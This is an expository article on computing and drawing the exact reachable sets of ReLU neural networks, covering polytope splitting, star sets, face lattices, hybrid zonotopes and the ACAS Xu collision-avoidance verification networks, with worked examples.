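# Visualising the exact reachable sets of deep networks

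## ReLU networks, polytopes and reachable sets

The exact reachable set of a neural network is the set of all outputs it can produce from a chosen set of inputs. For networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a computer can calculate this set exactly and draw it. The set is a finite union of polytopes, which are bounded shapes with flat sides, such as polygons in the plane or cubes and pyramids in space. A computer can use the same geometry to draw the inputs that lead to a chosen output, the boundary between two decisions, and the pieces into which the network divides its input space.

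The usual way to find out what a network can output is to run it on examples. But Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the input space is effectively infinite, so a network can do well on a large sample and still fail on an input outside it. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, certification has included runs of 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judge even that insufficient for a neural network, because the network is a continuous function and faulty behaviour can occur between the tested points. A reachable set contains the network's outputs for every input in a chosen set, including untested ones.

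### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers and sends it through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming list by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and then applies a simple function, the activation function, to every entry separately. The ReLU is the activation function max(0, z): it leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero. If h₀ is the network's input, layer number k computes

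hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

The final layer usually omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Training sets the weights and biases, and everything below concerns a trained network, in which they are fixed.

Each entry of a hidden layer (any layer before the final one) is a unit, and for a given input a unit is either on, with a positive output, or off, with output zero. The list of which units are on and which are off is the activation pattern of that input. Once the pattern is fixed, nothing non-linear remains. A unit that is on multiplies its value by 1 and a unit that is off multiplies it by 0, so the ReLUs of a layer amount to a matrix D with ones and zeros on its diagonal. With two hidden layers the output becomes

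f(x) = Tx + t, where T = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and t = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for any number of layers. It has the same form, with one matrix and one constant vector per pattern. A network has finitely many units and therefore finitely many patterns, so it is "piecewise linear", meaning a patchwork of finitely many linear maps, each with a constant added.

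*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes an example network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of three units each, one output, and no biases. The first layer applies the ReLU to x₁, x₂ and −x₂, giving p, q and r. The second layer applies the ReLU to −p + q − r, to q and to r. The output is the second layer's first value, minus its second, plus its third.

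For the input (1, 2), both layers give 1, 2, 0, and the output is −1. The first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, so the pattern is 110110. For an input to have this pattern, the first layer requires x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0. Given those, the second layer requires x₂ − x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Most of these conditions are redundant, and together they reduce to x₂ > x₁ > 0, a wedge in the plane. On the whole wedge the output is (x₂ − x₁) − x₂ = −x₁.

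### Why the pieces are polyhedra

The same reasoning works in any ReLU network. The value entering a first-layer unit is linear in the input plus a constant, so requiring the unit to be on, or off, gives a linear inequality. With the pattern of on and off units fixed, the layer's outputs are also linear in the input plus a constant, so each second-layer unit adds a linear inequality in the original input, as does each unit in later hidden layers. A set of points that satisfies finitely many linear inequalities is a polyhedron, and a bounded polyhedron is a polytope. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) counts one inequality per hidden unit, however deep the network.

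An "on" condition requires a value to be strictly greater than zero, which excludes the boundary, so neighbouring pieces never share a point. Most authors add the missing boundaries back and let neighbours overlap there. The overlap creates no ambiguity because a ReLU network is continuous, so the two formulas agree on the shared boundary.

Not every pattern occurs. Huchette and colleagues give an example with three units acting on a two-dimensional input. Each unit switches along a straight line, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven areas, so at least one of the eight conceivable patterns is missing. A second-layer unit switches along a line that is straight in the space of that layer's inputs, but in the original input space the line bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line. In the small network above, the unit that computes −p + q − r switches along the left half of the horizontal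 axis, then turns at the origin, where the first unit switches on, and runs up the diagonal.

The standard name for one of these pieces is a linear region, but the literature does not agree on what the term covers. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and traced several small errors in published work to confusion between them. Their small network shows how far the counts can drift apart:

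- Seven activation patterns occur, out of 64 conceivable ones.
- Two of the seven belong to half-lines with no area, which leaves five.
- A division into convex pieces (pieces without dents) on which the output follows a single formula needs only four.
- Merging all connected pieces with the same formula leaves three, since the network as a whole computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)), and the only formulas it ever uses are 0, −x₁ and −x₂.

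From here on, a linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. This definition suits the algorithms that compute exact sets, because they track when units switch on or off. Its drawback is that two neighbouring regions may have the same linear map, in which case the boundary between them marks a change inside the network that does not affect the output.

### Four sets and the spaces they live in

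Here f is the network, X is a chosen set of inputs and Y is a chosen set of outputs. The last column of the table gives each set for the small network, where X is the square in which both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

| Set | Definition | Space | In the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output set | all f(x) for x in X | output space | the interval from −1 to 1 |
| Preimage | all x in X with f(x) in Y | input space | for outputs of −0.5 or less: the square where both inputs are at least 0.5 |
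| Linear region | all x with a given activation pattern | input space | for pattern 110110: the wedge x₂ > x₁ > 0 |
| Decision boundary | all x at which the two best scores tie | input space | against a rival score fixed at −0.5: the left and bottom edges of the preimage square |

Only the output set lies in the network's output space. Each point in a plot of this set is an output the network produces, but the plot does not show which input produced it. The preimage, the linear regions and the decision boundary lie in input space. The two kinds of plot are easy to confuse because both tend to appear as coloured polygons.

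The output set is a union of polytopes because a linear map plus a constant sends a polytope to a polytope. Each linear region, restricted to X, has its own such map, and the output set is the union of the resulting images. A splitting algorithm finds the regions that occur without trying every possible activation pattern. The images can be much smaller than the regions they come from. In the small network, the whole upper left quarter of the input square, where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, maps to 0. The output set therefore shows which outputs are possible, but not how much of the input space leads to each.

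A preimage is a union of polytopes, divided by the same boundaries. The square in the table consists of two triangles that meet on the diagonal, one where the output is −x₁ and one where it is −x₂. Together they form a convex shape, but other preimages can be non-convex or disconnected.

The decision boundary matters when a network outputs one score per class or action and the best score determines the choice. Inside one linear region, the difference between two scores is linear plus a constant, so the boundary there is normally flat, a segment in two dimensions or a polygon in three. It can bend only where it passes from one region to the next, as in the table's example at (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the diagonal. Two scores can also tie over a whole area. If the rival's fixed score were 0 instead of −0.5, the small network would tie with it on the entire upper left quarter of the square.

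### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the work on exact sets is tested on a family of networks built for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. The system's designers first used dynamic programming to compute the right manoeuvre for every situation, and stored the resulting scores in a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that thinning out the table by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics could hold only about 120 megabytes. They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in a few megabytes.

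Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft (the "ownship") and another (the "intruder"). The system chops two of them into steps: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which takes nine values from 0 to 100 seconds, and the previous advisory, which takes five. Each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Verification papers label these networks by two numbers, so that N₂,₃ is the network for the second previous advisory (weak left) and the third time value (5 seconds). The other five quantities are the inputs of every network:

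- the distance to the intruder
- the angle at which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's own heading, relative to the ownship's
- the speed of the ownship
- the speed of the intruder

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, which lets the aircraft carry on, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype that selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each of its networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all. Julian and colleagues describe a related set of networks that has 45 units per layer and selects the advisory with the highest score, so readers can interpret a picture of ACAS Xu scores only if they know which set it shows.

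These networks are tiny by current AI standards, but describing a single linear region still takes 300 inequalities in five variables. The 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, though only a minute share can occur.

Katz and colleagues tested a safety rule that can be stated geometrically. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying almost straight at the ownship, with both aircraft faster than about 950 feet per second. These ranges form a five-dimensional box of inputs, and for every input in the box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The outputs that break the rule, those in which no other advisory scores lower, form a polyhedron in the five-dimensional output space. The rule holds if the output set of the box does not intersect that polyhedron. Katz and colleagues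 proved that it holds for all 42 networks to which it applies.

### Where the pictures come from

Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for a single input that breaks the rule, without computing the output set. It ends with either such an input or a proof that none exists, unless it runs out of time. In the same year, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, computed the entire output set, layer by layer, as a union of polyhedra. They define a network as safe exactly when this set contains no unsafe output. They wanted the exact set because it can show either that a network is safe or that it is unsafe. Many faster methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole output set and possibly more. If an over-approximation contains no unsafe outputs, the network is safe,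 but if it contains some, the network may still be safe because it may never produce them.

Maps of linear regions grew out of more theoretical work, which required neither a safety rule nor a trained network. In 2014, Pascanu and colleagues and Montúfar and colleagues asked how many linear pieces a network of a given shape can have, and used that number to measure how complicated a function the network can represent. Stargalla and colleagues trace the use of region counts as a standard measure to those two papers.

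Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) bring the two lines of work together in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*. Each polytope in an exact output set is the image of one linear region, so computing the output set also lists the regions inside the input box. Yang and colleagues store each output polytope with the region it came from, which lets them recover every input that produces a chosen set of outputs, and they ran the method on the ACAS Xu networks. They also equate the number of output polytopes with the number of linear regions, but the two counts can differ because they define a linear region as a largest convex piece on which the network is linear, whereas their procedure splits the input wherever a unit switches. On the small network, it would return five polytopes, although four convex pieces are enough.

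## How the exact output set is computed

A program computes a network's output set by sending a whole polytope of inputs through the layers, instead of the single point it would send to find one output. Applying the weights to a polytope is much like applying them to a point, and it moves, stretches and turns the polytope. The ReLUs are harder to apply, because a unit can be on at some points in a polytope and off at others. When that happens, the program cuts the polytope in two and treats the parts separately. The output set is the union of all the parts that reach the last layer.

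### One layer, step by step

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the procedure that handles one unit at a time. Suppose the input to a layer with weights W, biases b and n units is a polytope.

1. Map the polytope by the weights, so that each point h becomes z = Wh + b. The result lies in a space with n dimensions, and its coordinate zᵢ is the value that enters unit i.
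2. Cut the polytope along the plane z₁ = 0. Unit 1 is on in one part and off in the other.
3. Flatten the part where z₁ is negative, by setting z₁ to zero at each of its points. This presses the part onto the cutting plane. The positive part stays as it is.
4. Repeat the cut and the flattening for units 2 to n, each time on all the pieces so far, and pass every piece on to the next layer.

With more than three units, the "plane" is a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. If the final layer has no ReLUs, the program only applies that layer's affine map.

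Many cuts are unnecessary, so before each one the program finds the smallest and largest values of zᵢ on the piece. If zᵢ is never negative, the program leaves the piece unchanged, and if zᵢ is never positive, it flattens the whole piece. The program cuts a piece in two only if the piece lies on both sides of the plane. A network with N units can therefore produce at most 2ᴺ pieces from one input polytope, reaching that number only if every unit cuts every piece. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* that the order of the units within a layer does not affect the result.

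Bak and colleagues' program keeps a list of unfinished pieces, each with the layer and unit it has reached. It takes a piece from the list, moves it past one unit, and puts the one or two results back. Every returned piece is further along, so the list eventually empties. The program can process the most or least advanced piece first. Bak and colleagues prefer the most advanced because this keeps the list much shorter and often finds an unsafe output early. Computing the entire output set requires finishing every piece in either order, so in that case their preferred order mainly saves memory.

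### A network with two hidden units

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₁ = h₁, y₂ = h₂ + 0.5.

Let the input set be the square in which x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The values entering the hidden units are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. This map sends the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), so the square becomes a larger square with its corners on the axes.

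The first unit cuts this shape along the vertical axis, where z₁ = 0. The right half, a triangle with corners (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, −2), stays as it is. Flattening pushes the left half sideways onto the vertical axis, where it becomes the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2).

The second unit cuts both pieces along the horizontal axis, where z₂ = 0. The upper half of the triangle, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), stays, while the lower half collapses upwards into the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The upper half of the vertical segment also stays, and its lower half shrinks to the point (0, 0).

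The output layer adds 0.5 to the second coordinate of every point. The four resulting pieces are a triangle with corners (0, 0.5), (2, 0.5) and (0, 2.5), its bottom edge, its left edge, and the corner where those edges meet. Their union is the triangle.

The two cuts run along the diagonals of the input square and divide it into four equal quarters. Only the right-hand quarter fills the triangle, and the map doubles its area. The top and bottom quarters each collapse onto an edge of the triangle. In the left-hand quarter both hidden units are off, so every input there, such as (−0.7, 0.2), maps to the corner (0, 0.5).

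### The record behind each piece

This collapse is not visible in the finished triangle, but it is visible in the record that Yang and colleagues keep for each piece. Each record consists of a piece of the input set, a matrix M and an offset d, such that every input x in that piece currently has the value Mx + d. At the start, the piece is the whole input set, M is the identity matrix and d is zero. The three operations then update the record as follows.

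- Mapping replaces M with WM and d with Wd + b. The input piece does not change.
- Cutting divides the input piece. Since z = Mx + d, the condition zᵢ = 0 is the same as mᵢ · x + dᵢ = 0, where mᵢ is row i of M. This equation describes a plane in the input space, and the program cuts the input piece along it.
- Flattening sets row i of M and entry i of d to zero in the record for the negative side.

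Only cutting changes a polytope, and the cutting happens in the input space, which often has far fewer dimensions than the layers. For an ACAS Xu network, every cut is through a five-dimensional polytope.

The worked network ends with four records, and in all of them d is (0, 0.5).

| Quarter of the input square | Activation pattern | Rows of M | Output piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | the triangle |
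| Top | 10 | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | the bottom edge |
| Bottom | 01 | (0, 0) and (1, −1) | the left edge |
| Left | 00 | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | the corner (0, 0.5) |

One example is the output (1, 0.5), in the middle of the bottom edge. In the right quarter, the equations x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 have one solution, the input (0.5, 0.5). In the top quarter, only the first equation applies, and every input on the segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) satisfies it. A program could drop the two edges and the corner from its list without changing the output set, because the triangle already contains them, but it would then lose most of the inputs that lead to (1, 0.5).

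### Why a union of polytopes stays a union of polytopes

The proof relies on each operation turning a polytope into one or more polytopes. A polytope is the set of all weighted averages of its vertices (its corners). A linear map plus a constant sends a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images. The image of a polytope is therefore the set of all weighted averages of finitely many points, which is also a polytope. A cut adds one inequality to a bounded shape, so each side of the cut is a polytope. Flattening multiplies every point by an identity matrix with one diagonal entry set to zero. This is a linear map, so the result is again a polytope.

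Each operation thus turns one polytope into one or two. If the program starts with several polytopes, it can handle them separately, because the image of a union is the union of the images. The network has finitely many units, so the process ends with a finite union of polytopes. This union is exact because each input belongs to some piece at every stage, so no output is missing, and every point of a piece is the value for some input, so none is added.

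*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the input-output pairs of a ReLU network form a union of polyhedra, without going through the layers in order. It collects the network's input, internal values and output into one list of numbers. If s is the value entering a ReLU and z the value leaving it, then either s ≥ 0 and z = s, or s ≤ 0 and z = 0. An activation pattern selects one alternative for every unit, and the lists that fit the pattern form a polyhedron, so the lists that obey all the rules of the network form a union of polyhedra. Dropping the internal values leaves the input-output pairs, which still form a union of polyhedra because dropping coordinates is a linear map.

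Xiang and colleagues proved the result for a whole layer at once. They write P for the diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that appeared above as D. Suppose the incoming polytope consists of the points x with Ax ≤ c, and let I be the identity matrix. For a given P, the points at which exactly this combination of units is on satisfy

Ax ≤ c, P(Wx + b) ≥ 0 and (I − P)(Wx + b) ≤ 0,

apart from the question of which piece owns the boundary. The layer turns these points into the piece

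y = P(Wx + b).

The output set of the layer is the union of these pieces over all 2ⁿ choices of P.

The paper's formula for layers with some units on and some off seems to contain an error. The text correctly derives y = Px for the ReLU step, but the displayed formula after it, the two theorems that build on it and the pseudocode all omit P, so they cut the polytope but never flatten the negative part. In the worked network, the top quarter would then produce a triangle that reaches down to z₂ = −2, although a ReLU never has a negative output. The paper's drawing of a two-dimensional case correctly shows these pieces lying flat on the axes, so the omission is probably a typesetting error. One of the theorems also has a minus sign in front of a bias term where its proof and the pseudocode correctly have a plus.

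### 1,250 polyhedra from 49 units

Xiang and colleagues tried their method on a network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven ReLUs each, and two outputs. They drew all the weights and biases at random. The input set was the cube in which every input lies between −1 and 1, and the computed output set was a union of 1,250 polyhedra.

The 49 units have 2⁴⁹ possible patterns, or about 563 trillion, but most never occur, for the geometric reason described earlier. In the first layer, for example, seven planes can divide three-dimensional space into at most 64 parts, half the number of possible patterns (128), and some of those parts may lie outside the cube. The program found 20 polyhedra after the first layer and 1,250 by the last hidden layer.

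As a check, they ran the network on a regular grid of inputs and plotted 8,000 outputs, all of which fell inside the computed set. This kind of test can show that the set is missing a piece but not that it includes too much, since an oversized set would also contain all the sampled outputs.

They then used the set to answer two safety questions without running the network again. They treated two squares in the output plane, each two units wide, as unsafe. The square centred on (0, 0) did not touch the output set, so the network is safe with respect to it. The square centred on (0, 5) overlapped the set, so some input in the cube leads to an output there.

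The computation took 1,238 seconds on one core of a personal computer, roughly one second for each polyhedron in the result. With four cores it took 705 seconds. The work is easy to divide in principle because no piece depends on any other, but Yang and colleagues found that their Python program added overhead by copying its memory to every parallel process at each layer. They therefore wrote a second version that runs the first few layers as before and then splits the work among the processes only once.

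Twenty minutes is a long time for a network of 49 units. One reason is the whole-layer formula. As printed, the algorithm tries all 128 patterns of a layer on every incoming polytope, even though most lead to an empty set. For a layer of 50 units, as in the ACAS Xu networks, it would try more than 10¹⁵ patterns on each polytope. The unit-by-unit procedure avoids this because it never follows a branch that contains no points. The other reason is how the program represents a polytope.

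### How to store a polytope

A computer can describe the same polytope in several ways, and the description determines which operations are fast. The program has to map, cut and flatten polytopes, and it also has to compute the range of each zᵢ to check whether a cut is necessary.

| Description | Map | Cut | Flatten | Range of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | slow | fast | slow | linear program |
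| Vertices | fast | slow | fast | read from the vertices |
| Face lattice | fast | follow the edges | fast | read from the vertices |
| Facet-vertex incidence matrix | fast | follow the edges | fast | read from the vertices |
| Star set | fast | fast | fast | linear program |
| Hybrid zonotope | fast | replaced by an on/off variable | fast | bounds computed beforehand |

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves one quickly, but computing the output set exactly can require several for every piece.

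Inequalities make the cut easy, because the program only has to add one more to the list. Mapping is harder. If the weight matrix has no inverse, the program cannot simply rewrite the old inequalities in the new coordinates. Flattening always causes this problem, because it sends many points to the same place and so has no inverse. The usual remedy is to convert the inequalities into a list of vertices, map the vertices, and convert back, but both conversions take a lot of computation. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which describes a verification program, gives the computation needed for mapping and for these conversions as the main reasons why the polyhedron method does not scale.

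A list of vertices has the opposite strengths. To map the polytope, the program multiplies each vertex by the matrix and adds the constant. To flatten it, the program sets one coordinate of each vertex to zero. It can then discard any points that are no longer corners. Cutting the polytope is harder because new corners appear where edges cross the plane, and the list does not include the edges.

In *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) find the edges by testing every pair of vertices. No edge joins a pair if its midpoint is also a weighted average of the polytope's vertices that leaves out at least one of the two. Once an edge is known, simple arithmetic gives the point where a coordinate reaches zero. In their two-dimensional example, an edge runs from (−0.988, 1.453) to (1.596, 0.102). The first coordinate reaches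 zero after a fraction 0.988 / (0.988 + 1.596) = 0.382 of the way, which puts the new corner at (0, 0.936). The search for edges is the slow part, because even a polytope with 32 vertices has 496 pairs to test.

Yang and colleagues avoid that search by storing the edges from the start. Their face lattice lists all the faces of a polytope, from vertices and edges up to the facets (the flat sides of highest dimension), and records which faces contain which. Mapping moves the vertices but doesn't change the lattice. To make a cut, the program looks for edges with one end on each side of the plane. The plane also crosses every larger face that contains such an edge, and its intersection with each crossed edge or larger face is a new face one dimension lower. For example, a plane that separates one corner of a tetrahedron from the other three crosses three edges and three triangular sides, so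 the cut creates three new vertices, three new edges, and the triangle they enclose.

Flattening could make the lattice wrong, since a triangle that collapses into a segment no longer has a triangle's faces. The record avoids this problem because the lattice describes the input piece, which the program cuts but never flattens.

A face lattice grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A five-dimensional box has 243 faces, counting the box itself, and the lattice also stores the links between them. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues use a more compact description, the facet-vertex incidence matrix, which has a row for each facet, a column for each vertex, and a 1 wherever the vertex lies on the facet. The matrix for a cube has six rows and eight columns, with four 1s in each row, and the matrix for a five-dimensional box has ten rows and 32 columns. The edges can still be recovered from the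 matrix. In a cube, for example, two corners that share an edge have two facets in common, while corners diagonally opposite on one side have only one. As with the lattice, mapping changes only the positions of the vertices, and the program reads the range of a unit from them without solving a linear program.

Every method that lists vertices scales poorly with the number of inputs. If a network takes a 28 by 28 pixel image and each pixel can vary within a range, the input set is a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, although 1,568 inequalities are enough to describe it.

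### Star sets

Star sets keep the inequalities and avoid the slow mapping. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, who introduced them for neural networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a set by a centre c, a matrix G and a polytope Q given by inequalities. The set consists of all points c + Gα with α in Q. To map it, the program multiplies c and G by the weights and adds the biases to c, and Q stays the same. Flattening sets one entry of c and one row of G to zero. For a cut, suppose the program wants to keep the points z with v · z ≤ e. Substituting z = c + Gα gives

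(vG)α ≤ e − v · c,

which is one more inequality for Q.

Bak and colleagues begin with c = 0, G equal to the identity matrix and Q equal to the input set, so α is the network's input. The star set is then the same record as in the worked example, with Q for the input piece, G for M and c for d. A star set describes the input piece by inequalities, whereas the face-lattice method describes it by its faces. In the worked network, the star for the top quarter has the four inequalities of the square plus α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.

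The description of each star stays small even in a deep network, because each unit adds at most one inequality and the number of variables never grows. For a box of inputs to an ACAS Xu network, a star has five variables and at most 310 inequalities, ten for the box and 300 for the units. The number of stars, however, can double at every unit. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that their exact star program ran more than 70 times faster than the polyhedron method on the ACAS Xu networks.

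Finding the range of each unit over a star set requires solving linear programs. The *NNV* program reduces their number by first estimating a unit's range from the ranges of the individual variables in α, as if Q were a box. This estimate contains the true range, so if it lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit's sign is fixed and *NNV* can skip the linear programs for that unit.

If Q were always a box, the star would be a zonotope, which is the image of a box under a linear map plus a constant. Zonotopes are fast to map, and their ranges are simple sums. But a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, and half of one usually is not. Bak and colleagues point out that no zonotope can represent a triangle, such as the one in the worked example. An exact method based on plain zonotopes would therefore fail at the first cut that leaves an asymmetric piece.

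### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope can represent the whole output set as a single object, without splitting it into a list of pieces. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, define it as the set of all points

c + Gξ + Hβ, where Aξ + Bβ = r.

Each entry of ξ can take any value from −1 to 1, but each entry of β must be either −1 or 1. The columns of G and H are the generators, and the equation restricts the combinations of ξ and β.

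The graph of a ReLU has two straight segments, flat for negative inputs and rising for positive inputs, so one switch can represent the ReLU by selecting the segment. According to *zonoLAB* (2023), which describes a software toolbox for these sets, the graph of a single ReLU needs four continuous generators, one switch and two equations. A network with N units and an input box with m dimensions needs m + 4N continuous generators, N switches and 3N equations. The worked network would therefore need ten generators, two switches and six equations. An ACAS Xu network would need 1,205 generators, 300 switches and 900 equations.

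Each of these graphs covers an interval from −a to a, and *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) notes that a has to be large enough. If a value outside the interval could enter a unit, the representation would not be exact, because the set would miss the outputs that depend on that value.

*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) emphasises that the number of switches grows only in proportion to the number of units, whereas star sets grow exponentially. The comparison is correct about the size of the description, but it overstates the saving. A set with N switches is a union of up to 2ᴺ polytopes, one for each switch setting, and the compact formula does not show which ones are empty. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) states that the method transfers the difficulty to a mixed-integer solver, a program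 that optimises over variables, some of which can take only discrete values such as on or off. It adds that hybrid zonotopes currently work only for small networks. To draw the output set as polygons, a program would still have to find every switch setting that gives a non-empty polytope, which is the same enumeration that the cutting methods carry out as they run.

Zhang and Xu compute bounds on the value entering each unit and add a switch only if that value can be either negative or positive. If the number of switches is limited, their method ranks the units that need one by how much error a simpler shape would introduce, and gives switches to those with the largest error. The other units get the simpler shape, so the result is an over-approximation unless the limit is high enough for every unit that needs a switch to have one.

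## Drawing the output set, and what the drawing shows

A program can draw an output set directly only if the network has two or three outputs. Xiang and colleagues' random network had two, so their 1,250 polyhedra could be drawn directly. An ACAS Xu network has five, one score for each advisory, so a flat figure of its output set is a projection that leaves out three of them. Each output appears as a point, and two outputs that differ only in the missing scores appear as the same point.

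### From five scores to a flat figure

The program draws the set one piece at a time. It stores each piece as a polytope of inputs, a matrix M and an offset d. To plot one score against another, it uses only the rows of M and entries of d for those two scores.

1. Multiply each vertex of the input polytope by these two rows and add the two entries of d. Each vertex becomes a point on the page.
2. Find the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex polygon that contains them all.
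3. Fill in the polygon.
4. Do the same for every other piece, on the same axes.

Dropping coordinates is a linear map, so the convex hull of the projected vertices is exactly the projection of the piece. Many of the projected vertices lie inside this polygon and don't affect its shape. For example, a five-dimensional box has 32 vertices, but its two-dimensional projection has at most ten corners.

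Every output belongs to some piece, so the overlaid polygons form the exact projection of the whole set. This works only because the program computes a separate hull for each piece. A single hull around all the points would fill in every notch and hole, so the figure would include pairs of scores that the network never produces.

The method requires the vertices of the set. A program that uses star sets has only inequalities, so it has to compute the vertices before drawing. *NNV* uses a separate polytope library, the MPT toolbox, for its plots.

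### What a reader can take from it

The figure's width shows the exact range of the score on the horizontal axis, and its height shows the exact range of the score on the vertical axis. Leaving out the remaining scores does not change these ranges.

The shape shows which pairs of values can occur together. A vertical line at a given value of the first score crosses the figure at exactly the values the second score can take with it. If the figure is a thin strip that rises to the right, the two scores rise together, and knowing one narrows down the other. However, a relation among three scores can be invisible even in plots of every pair.

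The two scores are equal along the diagonal. In the version of ACAS Xu that chooses the lowest score, a figure entirely on one side of the diagonal means that one of the two advisories beats the other for every input in the box. The rule about an oncoming intruder, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score, so a single plot can prove that a network obeys the rule if it shows that some other advisory always scores lower.

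An empty area inside the outline means that no input in the box produces any pair of scores in that area. Projection can hide such a gap, because another part of the set may project onto the same area, but it cannot create one. The figure for a single input box should be one connected piece, because the box is connected and the network is continuous, so the output set and its projection are connected too. If the figure shows separate pieces, the program has lost part of the set.

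Finally, if the figure also includes the projection of an unsafe zone, a reader can see how far the outputs stay from that zone. Dropping coordinates can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so the true distance is at least as large as the one drawn. This distance is between output scores and doesn't measure how much the inputs would have to change to produce an unsafe output.

### Two ACAS Xu networks

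Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety rules for these networks, numbered Properties 1 to 10. The rule about an oncoming intruder described earlier is Property 3. Property 4 covers an intruder straight ahead that is flying away from the ownship but is slower than it. Both properties forbid "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score.

Yang and colleagues drew the output set of network N₄,₇ for Property 4 in two separate plots. They report 216 polytopes for this case, which the face-lattice program computed in 0.57 seconds on eight processors. They then ran the network on 2,000 random inputs and marked the outputs on the plots as blue stars. All the outputs lay inside the set or on its edge.

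The input ranges printed with this figure do not quite match Property 4, in which the intruder's relative heading is zero. The printed heading range is 3.1 to 3.14 radians, almost exactly opposite to the ownship's heading, which means the intruder is oncoming. The other four ranges fit the property, including an intruder speed of 700 to 800 feet per second. Either the printed heading is an error or the figure shows a different box from the one in its caption.

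Another published figure comes from the Python program Veritex. *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, describes it as a tool for computing exact sets and retraining unsafe networks. Shaddadi's online guide to the program, *Veritex*, includes two plots of network N₂,₁ for Properties 3 and 4 together. One shows the first score against the second, and the other shows the first against the third. Each plot overlays two output sets because the two properties have separate input boxes, so islands would not indicate an error here.

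N₂,₁ has the same number of units as N₄,₇ but a far more fragmented output set. Yang and colleagues counted 16,179 polytopes for Property 3 and 5,066 for Property 4, so each of the Veritex plots contains about 21,000 polygons if the program draws them all. Across the 45 networks, the count for Property 4 runs from 157 to 19,143. In a figure with a single fill colour, neighbouring polygons merge into one shape, so the fragmentation isn't visible.

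With so many polygons, drawing can take longer than checking. Shaddadi estimates that Veritex needs about 2 minutes to verify all the cases in a published evaluation and about 40 minutes to produce the figures and tables, most of it for plotting the sets. Those figures also include repaired networks, and some cover much larger input boxes. For N₂,₁ alone, the box that Properties 1 and 2 share leads to 193,080 polytopes. To draw the set, a program has to project every piece, compute its hull and plot it, whereas to check a property it only has to find out whether any piece reaches the unsafe zone.

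### What overlaid samples test

A sampled output that falls outside the figure proves that the program has lost part of the set. If every sample falls inside, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of pieces. With 216 pieces, 2,000 samples give an average of about nine per piece, but a piece that holds 0.15% of the input box still has a 5% chance of receiving no sample, and smaller pieces have a higher chance. On N₂,₁ with Property 3, the same number of samples would leave at least 14,179 of the 16,179 pieces untested.

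A check by eye is weaker still. If the program loses a piece, a sample from that piece may fall inside the projection of another piece and look normal. A proper test has to compare the sample with the set in all five dimensions.

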